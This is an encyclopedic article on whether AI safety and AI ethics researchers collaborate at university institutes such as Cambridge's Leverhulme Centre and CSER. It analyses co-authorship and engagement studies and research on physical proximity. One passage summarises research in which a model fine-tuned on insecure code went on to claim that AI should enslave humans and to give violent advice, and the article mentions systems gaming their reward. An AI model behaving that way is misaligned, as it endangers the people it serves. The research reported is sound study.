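# University centres that house both existential-risk and AI ethics research

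## Two research communities and the centres that house both

Researchers who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) fall roughly into two communities. AI safety researchers work on preventing advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, including loss of human control. AI ethics researchers work on fairness, accountability, transparency, rights and the social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use. The communities developed separately, publish in different places and have quarrelled in public. A few universities nonetheless employ or fund people from both, sometimes under the name of a single institute. Cambridge, Oxford, Stanford, Mila in Montreal and Toronto are five places where one can examine whether the two groups work together or only share an affiliation.

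### One question from each community

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct or follow a language model's racial bias when it recommends job candidates and they make the final choice. The 528 participants read a job description and five résumés and picked three people to interview. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, varying which racial group they favoured and how strongly. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they saw no recommendation or an unbiased one. When the recommendations were biased, participants followed them, choosing the favoured group up to 90% of the time, whether the bias matched common stereotypes or ran against them.

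That last detail matters more now than it did in 2025. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name. The one model from 2023 favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. Models from 2024 onwards either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3.01 points. So the direction of the bias depends on which model the employer buys, and the reviewer's habit of deferring to the model is a problem either way.

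The safety question is whether a model trained to do one narrow bad thing also behaves badly elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were malicious, such as claims that AI should enslave humans or violent advice in response to a harmless query. The original model gave no such answers. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, so the researchers suspect that the intent the answers seem to express matters more than the faulty code.

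A chatbot's talk of slavery does little harm, but safety researchers care about the result because it bears on alignment, and because a failure that nobody predicted could be far worse in a system with real power. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or society intend, though people dispute whose intentions count. Safety researchers worry more about catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity could recover. This includes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance and disinformation.

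The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the difference between the two fields mostly one of emphasis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that one appealing definition, under which AI safety includes any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations actually think and talk. That definition would erase the distinction, since it would count the hiring experiment as AI safety. How researchers classify themselves is a better guide for a study of how the two groups get along.

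Some faults concern both fields. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes a health-care algorithm meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a stand-in for need, and because the American health system had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that when a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look at the social system whose old inequities the software encodes. Both explanations fit this algorithm, and a repair based on only one would probably be poor.

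### Origins, money and venues

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of losing control of machines to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The present safety community owes more to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end human history. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned such fears into engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward and how people can supervise work too large for them to check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, gave the safety community many recruits and much of its moral case.

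Much of this happened outside universities. Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the community's ideas spread through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions as well as research papers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their work to warn that members of a tight network that relies on trust and reputation may come to think alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* similarly argues that by building their own intellectual world, these researchers shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

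AI ethics research fits more easily into universities than existential-risk research does. It draws on applied philosophy, critical theory, and science and technology studies (the social study of how technical work is done). It grew in the 2010s as AI systems in use began to cause visible harm. Brauner and Chan describe how the Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments.

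The two communities are funded differently, though the difference is hard to quantify. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reports that safety had attracted philanthropies dedicated to existential risk, along with leaders of the AI industry. Ethics researchers have leaned more on university salaries, public grants and general-purpose foundations, though technology companies have also paid for some of their work. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers from both fields and interviewed 17. One interviewee, a governance researcher, had the impression that at a conference meant for everybody "the safety groups have money and presence". In the survey, technical and sociotechnical researchers (the latter study a technology together with the people and institutions around it) were about equally likely to complain of a lack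 of funds, but the question covered only research with human subjects.

The venues differ more plainly. Since 2018 ethics researchers have had two conferences of their own: FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, on AI, ethics and society, where Wilson and colleagues published the hiring experiment. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own, and their new work often appears as preprints and blog posts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the two literatures. It took its ethics papers straight from the proceedings of those two conferences, but its safety papers came from an older collection that had to be extended by hand with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Good safety papers do reach ordinary journals, and Betley and colleagues published theirs in *Nature* a year after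 the preprint. But a safety researcher can build a reputation without a university post, so a university institute has less to offer them.

The public dispute is mainly about attention. Many ethics researchers hold that talk of extinction diverts money and concern from people whom AI systems are hurting today. Researchers on the engineering side reply that calls for justice are often too vague to build anything from. Some critics go further. *Whose Safety?* (2026), following the researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, ties the intellectual roots of AI safety to eugenics, a link that safety researchers reject. Häggström, who places himself nearer the safety side, finds that demands for the other camp to step back come overwhelmingly from ethics. He also asks whether talk of extinction really draws attention away from ethics, and cites one study in which attention to AI ethics rose after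 the extinction warnings of spring 2023 and one experiment in which reading about safety made people more supportive of ethics work. He calls neither conclusive. The dispute matters for a shared institute because its director has a fixed number of posts to divide between the two fields.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

People often call ethics "near-term" and safety "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl, at Oxford, and Whittlestone, at Cambridge, show that these terms conflate four things: how advanced the systems are, when their effects occur, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree, and one can easily vary without the others. A biased hiring tool is a present system, but if enough employers use it for long enough, it could entrench inequalities that outlast everyone involved. Safety research can also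 study present systems, as the insecure-code experiment did by using a model that was already on sale.

The confusion has spoiled debates. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. The labels obscured the actual disagreement, which was over whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

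The term "long-term" has since become even less apt. Häggström proposes dropping it altogether because many leading experts now expect the critical developments within years. In Bo and colleagues' survey, researchers' ratings of urgency and severity also diverged. They judged both biased decisions and human extinction to be high-risk, but saw biased decisions as imminent and extinction as further off. Technical and sociotechnical researchers largely agreed on how severe each was.

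### What a university institute is

Most academics have their jobs in a department, which appoints and promotes them, usually with the approval of a faculty or school above it, and pays them from the regular budget. Departments also teach and examine students. An institute normally spans several departments and has a director, some money of its own and often a donor. It may employ researchers directly, frequently on contracts that end when a grant does, or pay part of the salary of someone whose permanent post is in law or computer science. A centre tends to be smaller than an institute and to form around one subject or one large gift.

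Universities use these words loosely, so a centre's name is less informative than which part of the university holds the posts. If the computer science department holds them, computer scientists decide whether a paper written with a sociologist counts towards promotion. Doctoral students feel the same pressure from supervisors. One told Bo and colleagues that they planned to "shoehorn" social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research to an adviser with no interest in those questions. An institute that controls neither promotion nor supervision can offer only small incentives for such work.

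An affiliate list involves even less. It is a web page naming people who work elsewhere in the university and have agreed to be listed. They may get seed grants, a desk or invitations to a seminar. The institute can show donors a long list and the researchers can add a line to their CVs, even if no two affiliates meet. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher can both be listed for years without reading each other's work.

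The five cases differ on just this point:

- **Cambridge** has an umbrella, the Institute for Technology and Humanity, over three centres, among them the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whose subjects include discrimination and automated warfare.
- **Oxford** had two separate bodies, the Institute for Ethics in AI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom led until it closed in 2024.
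- **Stanford** has the Institute for Human-Centered AI, which draws on faculty from across the campus.
- **Mila**, in Montreal, is a research institute that several universities share; its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has become a leading voice on catastrophic risk.
- **Toronto** has the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which brings together computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists.

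### Three tests of shared work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalised coexistence" for the arrangement most easily mistaken for collaboration, in which people share a venue or an institution but pursue separate agendas and avoid their disagreements. Typical signs are parallel panels with no exchange between them, speakers who each state their priorities without addressing the hard questions, and projects in which one side works on fairness and the other on alignment. This arrangement can be useful because a broad coalition can present a united front to regulators. They contrast it with "critical bridging", in which people work on shared problems and say openly where they differ. The two can look identical on an institute's website, so the tests for telling them apart have to use evidence that is hard to fake.

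The clearest evidence of collaboration between the two communities is co-authored papers, shared grants, and joint programmes, meaning research programmes with their own staff or budget that two centres, or researchers from both communities, run together. Roytburg and Miller, who found that over 80% of collaborations stay inside one community, counted co-authors rather than citations because people cite for many reasons, whereas co-authors have to engage with each other's research. They counted only conference papers, but for safety researchers, preprints should count as well. A panel event does not require that engagement, and neither does a mission statement that mentions both bias and extinction. Even an edited book may hold chapters whose authors never spoke, and a large grant may be split into unconnected projects. The insecure-code paper lists the University of Toronto and Stanford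 among its authors' affiliations, but this does not show that the Schwartz Reisman Institute or the Institute for Human-Centered AI was involved. Reading a paper also helps to establish how far it integrates the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grade integration on a four-step scale, on which a text that borrows a topic from the other field in passing reaches only the second step, and the fourth requires a framing, method or proposal that serves both.

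Evidence of shared hiring includes joint posts, appointment committees drawn from both communities, and people who move from one group to the other. Courtesy titles are the usual false positive, because they carry no salary and no vote. A post split between law and computer science is not evidence of shared hiring if both halves concern fairness. A move from a safety centre to an ethics centre is weak evidence if the person drops the old subject on arrival, or moved because the old centre closed. This test also misses many cases, because universities seldom publish who sat on a committee.

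The evidence for mixed teaching is a course whose syllabus and staff both cover the two fields. One guest lecture on extinction in a twelve-week ethics course is not enough, and neither is a degree that offers a safety module and an ethics module to different students. The reading list is much better evidence than the course title, which is nearly worthless. An institute should get no credit for networks that students build without its help. Bo and colleagues heard from junior researchers who, lacking any formal structure, built cross-field networks through student groups and cold emails.

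### The problem of the counterfactual

Even if an institute passes all three tests, it may not have caused any joint work. Researchers who already want to work across the divide have good reason to apply to a place that advertises both subjects, and those who think the other side foolish will go elsewhere. The same people might have written the same papers from two separate departments. It is also easiest for a university to found a shared institute where the relevant professors already get on. The selection bias could conceivably run the other way if a university created an institute because its researchers were not talking, in which case a modest amount of joint work would be an achievement.

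Differences in staff also make it harder to isolate the effect of an institute's structure. In Bo and colleagues' survey, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. An institute full of engineers would therefore tend to show less joint work than one full of lawyers, whatever its structure. Three interviewees said that supportive institutions made such collaboration easier, and three others said they lacked that support. This is some evidence for an effect, but Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from the attendance list of a conference meant to bring the two communities together, so their sample has the same selection problem as the institutes.

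No university has assigned researchers to institutes at random, so the effect of sharing an institute on collaboration can only be estimated roughly. One can check whether two co-authors were already writing together before the institute opened, or whether people who came for unrelated reasons later began to collaborate. One can also look at what happened to joint work when a centre closed, or compare an institute's record with how often safety and ethics researchers work together in general, if that rate is known.

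## How often safety and ethics researchers work together

How often safety and ethics researchers work together is known only roughly. Two studies have estimated how far apart the fields are, one by counting who writes papers with whom and the other by examining how papers in each field treat the other field. Both found little joint work, but they measured different things, and both have flaws that matter when comparing a particular institute with their results.

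### Counting co-authors

Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers, the proceedings of twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025. Four of the series cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They selected papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether safety or ethics was each paper's main topic. They needed the second step because the keywords alone had false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions by hand, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113, so the filter seems sound enough.

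Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to classify papers by field. Each paper's score was its number of safety matches divided by all its matches, so a score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything in between meant mixed. They classified 2,874 papers as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 (9.5%) as mixed. They scored authors in the same way, based on their papers. For the network analysis they kept only the 4,564 people with at least two papers: 1,233 pure safety authors, 1,003 pure ethics authors and 2,328 mixed ones.

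The study defines "safety" broadly. Its keyword list includes existential risk and power-seeking, but also robustness, explainability and even "testing". Someone who studies why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar photographs could count as a safety researcher. The study therefore measures the distance between ethics and a wide technical field. It is less direct evidence about people who work on existential risk, many of whose papers never go to these conferences.

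### Homophily, and what chance would give

The headline result is a homophily of 83.1%. Homophily is the share of collaborations that join people of the same group. If one draws a line between every two authors who have written a paper together, then

homophily = (safety–safety links + ethics–ethics links) ÷ all links

The measured share of same-field links, 83.1%, needs a baseline because it would be high by chance if nearly everyone worked in one field. Suppose a share *p* of authors are in safety, the rest are in ethics, and they pair off at random. Both partners are in safety with probability *p*², and both are in ethics with probability (1 − *p*)². With 1,233 pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics authors, *p* is 0.551, so the chance of a same-field pair is 0.304 + 0.201, or about 50.5%. The measured share is about 33 points higher. Cross-field links make up 16.9% of the total, about a third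 of the 49.5% expected from random pairing.

That calculation leaves out the mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated these authors when calculating the 83.1%. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations are with other ethics researchers. For every link between the two groups, those percentages imply 2.77 safety–safety links and 2.14 ethics–ethics links, so 4.92 of every 5.92 links, or 83.1%, are within a group. The same arithmetic reproduces the overall figure, to within rounding, in each of the four further counts they made after removing well-connected authors. They must therefore have counted only two groups, and either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one group.

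Roytburg and Miller's collaboration figures must include mixed authors, who have papers matching both safety and ethics keywords. By their definition, a pure safety author has no paper that matches an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has none that matches a safety keyword. A joint paper by two such people would have to match at least one of the lists, which would make one of them a mixed author. Pure authors from opposite sides can therefore never be co-authors in this data, and homophily among pure authors would be 100% by construction. Every link between the two sides must involve a mixed author, whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to a side by a rule they do not state. Their claim that over four in five collaborations join people "exclusively focused" on one field can't be right.

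Whatever the rule was, the published percentages imply that safety authors hold about 55% of the ends of all links, which again gives a chance baseline of about 51%.

A worse problem is that the labels and the links come from the same papers. Two co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords count towards both of their scores. For an author with only two papers, that is half the evidence. People who chose co-authors without regard to field would therefore still tend to share a label with them. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among the authors at random, and found significantly higher homophily in the real data. But shuffling also removes the similarity that shared papers create between co-authors' labels, so the test cannot detect this bias. Labelling each pair of authors only from papers they did not write together would fix the problem. Without that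 correction, 83.1% is probably too high, and the published figures are not enough to work out by how much.

The study contains a second network that mostly avoids this fault. It links papers that share an author and labels each paper by its own keywords, so a shared author does not by itself make two papers more likely to get the same label. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, against about 52% expected by chance, calculated as before. Roytburg and Miller attribute the drop from 83.1% to a few bridge authors, whose co-authored papers connect the two communities, though cleaner labels may explain some of it. However, this network measures whether researchers stick to one subject more than whom they choose to work with. Together, the two figures are fairly solid evidence that cross-field work is rarer than expected by chance, though probably not as rare as one collaboration in six.

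### Distance and bridge authors

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps separate two researchers, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. They could link 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps (coincidentally the same figure as the share of crossing links), compared with 21.5% in a network with randomly assigned labels. The full results are less clear-cut than this comparison.

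| Steps | Safety–safety pairs linked | Ethics–ethics pairs linked | Safety–ethics pairs linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is less likely to be connected to another ethics researcher than to a safety researcher. The ethics network is evidently more scattered than the safety network, and some of the apparent distance between the fields is distance within ethics. At seven steps, the average within-group figure and the cross-group figure differ by one percentage point, which is no longer statistically significant.

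The 21.5% baseline is also a little odd. Shuffling labels only among the pure authors would give an expected figure of about 18.6%, the average over all pairs of them. To reach 21.5%, the shuffle must have included other, better-connected people, presumably the mixed authors. If so, safety and ethics specialists are less than two points further apart than expected by chance, and the larger gap arises mainly because people who work on both subjects have more connections.

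The results on bridge authors also need careful interpretation. The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two communities, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. (The abstract gives the second figure for 5% of papers, but the analysis covers authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection between the fields depends on a small elite. When they shuffled the labels, however, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths and the top 5% on 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most co-authorship networks, and only about five of the 58 percentage points are specific to safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also call the connection extremely fragile, because the share of paths through the top 1% falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors, but the same happens in the shuffled network.

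Better evidence comes from removing the 400 best-connected authors. Homophily then rises from 83.1% to 90.7%, so these authors collaborate across safety and ethics more often than other authors do. An institute's joint work could easily depend on one or two of them and end when they leave.

### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how papers in each field treat the other field, but did not count co-authors. They used 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers retrieved up to July 2025, and they distinguish four modes of engagement. The tests of shared work set out earlier take their terms from two of these modes, compartmentalised coexistence and critical bridging. The other two are radical confrontation, in which one side tries to discredit the other, and disengagement, in which one side refuses to engage substantively with the other's concerns.

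For the revised version of October 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers using a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They gave it the title, abstract and full text of each paper, and it scored the paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. The engagement score rates how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions or the dispute between the fields. The integration score uses the four-step scale already described. They counted 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high, and combining the two scores gives the four modes. They left out 19 papers whose full text they could not find.

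| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 2.0% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 0.9% |

They checked the scores by marking 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes, and 100 of the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own score if the reasons persuaded them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures overstate how reliable the scores are, because the revised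 marks were no longer independent of the model's. The exact numbers in the rare modes are therefore uncertain. The overall pattern is much more reliable, since more than 90% of the papers would still be in the first row even if all three rare modes doubled in size.

The 95.4% in the first row measures silence about the other field rather than refusal to discuss it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as "a deliberate refusal to engage with the substance" of the tensions between the fields, but the model assigned it on the basis of low scores, and a paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never do, and most of them had no reason to. A paper that proves a theorem about fair rankings, for example, has no need to discuss loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe the disengaged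 papers as mostly narrow technical or empirical contributions, which fits this better than their definition does. The 95.4% would be evidence of refusal only if we knew how often papers in two neighbouring fields normally discuss each other, and the study has no such comparison.

The scoring is also strict about what counts as joint work. Under the model's instructions, a technical paper that combines a fairness measure with a robustness method integrates the fields only if it treats fairness as an ethics concern and robustness as a safety concern, and connects the two. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher could write a paper together that doesn't meet this condition, and the model would classify it as disengagement. The study has no data on co-authorship, so it can't correct for this.

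Compartmentalised coexistence has the opposite problem. It means high integration and low engagement, which may look quite different from two groups that merely share a venue. One paper in this group argues that developers should not alone decide how a language model behaves, and describes a public deliberation used as an alignment method. Most people would count that paper as a success if an institute's ethicists and engineers had produced it. It gets this label only because it does not address the safety field's main concerns. For judging institutes, the 72 papers in this group may be as good a sign of shared work as the 59 classed as bridging, but the two groups together make up only 3.7% of the total.

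Prunkl and Whittlestone's article on "near-term" and "long-term" is one example of a paper that bridges the fields. About 31% of the 59 bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, such as whose values a system should follow, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 deals with robustness against attacks and unfamiliar inputs, which 20% of the disengaged papers address. An institute with many philosophers and lawyers therefore has more obvious openings for joint work than one whose safety researchers mostly build more robust models.

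Ethics and safety papers also differ in how they engage with the other field. Radical confrontation accounts for 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers, while critical bridging accounts for 1.2% of ethics papers and 2.1% of safety papers. These differences are statistically significant but rest on small numbers, with only 21 bridging papers from ethics and 38 from safety. The sorting by field is also crude, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned papers by where they found them, so a paper on existential risk in the AIES proceedings counts as ethics.

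Neither study breaks its results down by institute, so neither tests whether sharing an institute affects how often safety and ethics researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller write that their analysis reveals a divide sustained by "institutional geography", meaning separate conferences, funding and departments, but they did not analyse where authors work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Humanity Institute and Mila only as sources of safety papers. They list the design of institutions, including joint doctoral programmes, among their open questions. Adding authors' affiliations to either data set could help answer that question.

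### What happens when scientists share a building

Research on science in general comes closer to answering the question, but it faces a selection problem because scientists who want to work together also try to sit near each other. In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2018) got round this by studying laboratory moves during asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris, home to the Université Pierre et Marie Curie. After the French government banned asbestos from public buildings, a separate agency took charge of the clean-up and, from 1997, moved the campus laboratories in five waves over 17 years. Researchers often had little notice and little say in where their labs went, and many ended up next to people they didn't know.

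Catalini combined the locations of the labs with 39,527 of their publications from 1980 to 2010. The moves put 383 pairs of labs into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one. He measured how joint research changed after each pair's move, and compared this with the change over the same period in pairs that had not moved together or apart. This controls for any fixed reason why two labs might like or dislike working together. Sharing a building raised the likelihood of joint research 3.5 times.

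However, only 0.4% of all lab pairs on the campus published together in any given year. If the pairs that the clean-up brought together started at that level, a rate 3.5 times as high would be 1.4%, or about one pair in seventy. People working there might barely notice the change, even though it is large in relative terms.

The selection problem appears in the same data. Before the moves, labs in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as labs in different ones. During the moves, the advantage shrank to 14%, which was not statistically significant. Labs forced to share a building were presumably poor matches, so moving in together raised their low collaboration rate, but not far above the rate for labs in different buildings. A university institute that puts safety and ethics researchers together could likewise make a real difference to how often they collaborate and still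 look unimpressive next to a department of like-minded people.

Separation had no significant effect on whether two labs collaborated. Catalini argues that the main obstacle is finding a partner, and that groups who already know each other's work can carry on at a distance. The topics of separated labs did diverge, while labs that came to share a building grew more alike in their topics and in the literature they cited. (He left each pair's joint papers out of that comparison, a precaution not taken in the safety–ethics count.) Joint work that continues after a centre closes does not prove that the centre was irrelevant, because the researchers may have met there years before. However, labs at Jussieu could be at most about 450 metres apart, and a researcher who loses a post and moves to another country faces a different sort of separation.

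Clancy, reviewing the study in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, notes that a shared building had a big effect on labs that normally worked on different things and hardly any on labs with similar topics, which would probably have met at conferences anyway. Safety and ethics researchers resemble the labs that benefited because they have separate venues. On this evidence, a shared building ought to help them more than it helps two groups of fairness researchers.

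But at Jussieu, nearness mostly changed which labs worked together, and collaboration between labs fell overall while labs did more on their own. During the moves, the share of affiliations on the labs' papers that belonged to other labs in the same building rose by about 1.6 percentage points, while the share belonging to labs elsewhere on the campus fell by about 3.7. Catalini suggests that the new neighbours may have been worse partners than the ones the labs would have picked, and he warns that without incentives to work across disciplines, scientists will turn first to whatever is easiest.

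### A ninety-minute introduction

The other good evidence comes from a true experiment, reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues redesigned a grant competition at Harvard Medical School that offered up to $800,000 for new clinical uses of medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The researchers randomly assigned the 402 participants to breakout rooms of 28 to 43 people, where they spent 90 minutes taking turns standing by a poster of their idea and looking at the others. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details of all participants, including those from other rooms and nights. Pairs differed only in whether they had been able to meet face to face in a room. Each application needed at least two investigators and was due about five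 weeks later.

Pairs who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than pairs who had been in different rooms (0.28% versus 0.16%). Boudreau and colleagues point out that these people already worked within one university system and could look each other up in an online directory, yet a short meeting still changed whom they worked with. They estimate that the effect was about a third as large as that of working in the same hospital.

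The result is less certain than the percentage suggests. It is significant at the 5% or the 10% level, depending on the statistical model. Rooms of that size make roughly 6,500 pairs, so about eighteen pairs applied together, compared with an expected ten or eleven. An application is also only the start of a collaboration, which may end there if the pair doesn't win the grant.

The experiment and the Paris study also differ on which pairs benefited most. Meeting helped most at Harvard when the two researchers worked in the same clinical area, whereas nearness helped most at Jussieu when they worked on different things. The length of contact may explain this. Ninety minutes may be enough for two cardiologists to find a project, but people from distant fields may first need months of lunches to understand each other's work. If so, the occasional joint workshop will do little for safety and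 ethics researchers, and years in the same corridor might do more. This is a guess from two studies with different outcomes, and the imaging grants may simply have suited pairs from the same specialty better.

Neither result may apply to an AI institute, because both studies concern scientists who did not know about each other or had never got round to talking. Safety and ethics researchers often know what the other side does, and some of them think it a waste of money. A shared building makes it easier to find a collaborator, but it does much less for people who already know the potential collaborators and don't want to work with them. Many institutes also don't provide a shared building, and neither study provides evidence that an affiliate list has any effect.

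The Paris rates give a rough sense of scale. An institute with ten safety researchers and ten ethics researchers has 100 possible pairs across the two fields. At the ordinary Jussieu rate of 0.4% a year, the expected number of collaborations over a decade is about four, counting a pair once for each year in which it publishes together. At 3.5 times that rate, the expected number is about fourteen. Those rates are for whole laboratories, which have more people and projects than a single researcher, so the numbers for individuals should be lower. Two or three joint papers in ten years would be a respectable result for an institute of that size, but too few to show whether the institute had caused them.

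## Cambridge: the Leverhulme Centre and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Cambridge is the most likely of the five places to have produced those two or three joint papers, because one of its AI centres grew out of the other. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. The University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)*, an advertisement for a new head of CSER, gives the year as 2015, probably because the centre had few researchers before then. CSER also studies pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and volcanic eruptions, so only some of its staff do AI safety research.

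### How the Leverhulme Centre began

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave Cambridge £10 million for a centre on AI. According to the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence*, the university and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, developed the winning proposal together. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) describes a stand-alone centre that would collaborate extensively with CSER.

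Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, wrote that the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI would be at the new centre's core. He said its remit would be broader than CSER's focus on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence. His example of a near-term problem was autonomous weapons, and he did not mention discrimination or privacy. The Leverhulme Centre thus began as a plan by existential-risk researchers to widen their subject, and the ethics researchers came later.

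The grant was large for the field, but it was spread over four sites and ten years, an average of £1 million a year. It supported the staff in Cambridge and partner groups under Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected about ten new postdoctoral posts in total. He thought the length of the grant mattered most, because it would let talented people expect a lasting career in the subject.

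Ethics was part of the centre's work soon after it opened in October 2016. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price describes ten projects. Some were technical, such as aligning AI reliably with human values or making machine learning fair and interpretable, and others dealt with democracy or the stories people tell about AI. Each project had its own academic leader, and most employed their own postdocs. Price hoped the projects would draw researchers from many fields into one community, but having separate leaders for alignment and fairness would also fit a centre where the two communities worked side by side in separate compartments. Either way, the division between them existed within the Leverhulme Centre, not only between it and CSER.

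### One institute, still three centres

On 21 November 2023 the university put both centres under a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), which builds AI systems. The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities. In the launch announcement, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, CHIA's director Anna Korhonen said the institute would bring together people who develop AI and people who investigate its implications. Dorian Peters, an associate director of the Leverhulme Centre, looked forward to integrating the centres "even more". The university announced research on the lessons of Covid-19, the misuse of generative AI and AI that responds to emotion, and said it planned more degrees and scholarships, but it gave no funding figures.

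Nearly three years later the centres are still separate. The Institute for Technology and Humanity describes its research as "spread across" all three, and its staff list is divided the same way. In May 2026 the institute's *Academic staff* page had 27 names, 20 of them at the Leverhulme Centre, five at CHIA and two at CSER. These numbers understate CSER's size, since the university's Centre for Science and Policy names at least ten members in its list, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*. None of the 27 holds posts in two centres. Korhonen and Stephen Cave, the philosopher who heads the Leverhulme Centre, each run a centre and jointly direct the institute, and everyone else has a single affiliation.

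Hiring since the merger has followed the same divisions. When the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six new faculty members, each centre got two. Their research subjects are less neatly divided. CSER's Alexandru Marcoci studies how AI affects social and democratic institutions, and CHIA's Umang Bhatt came from New York University, where he worked on making AI transparent, fair and accountable. Either would have fitted well at the Leverhulme Centre. This may mean that the centres now think about appointments together, or only that their interests overlap, and one can't tell which without knowing who sat on the committees.

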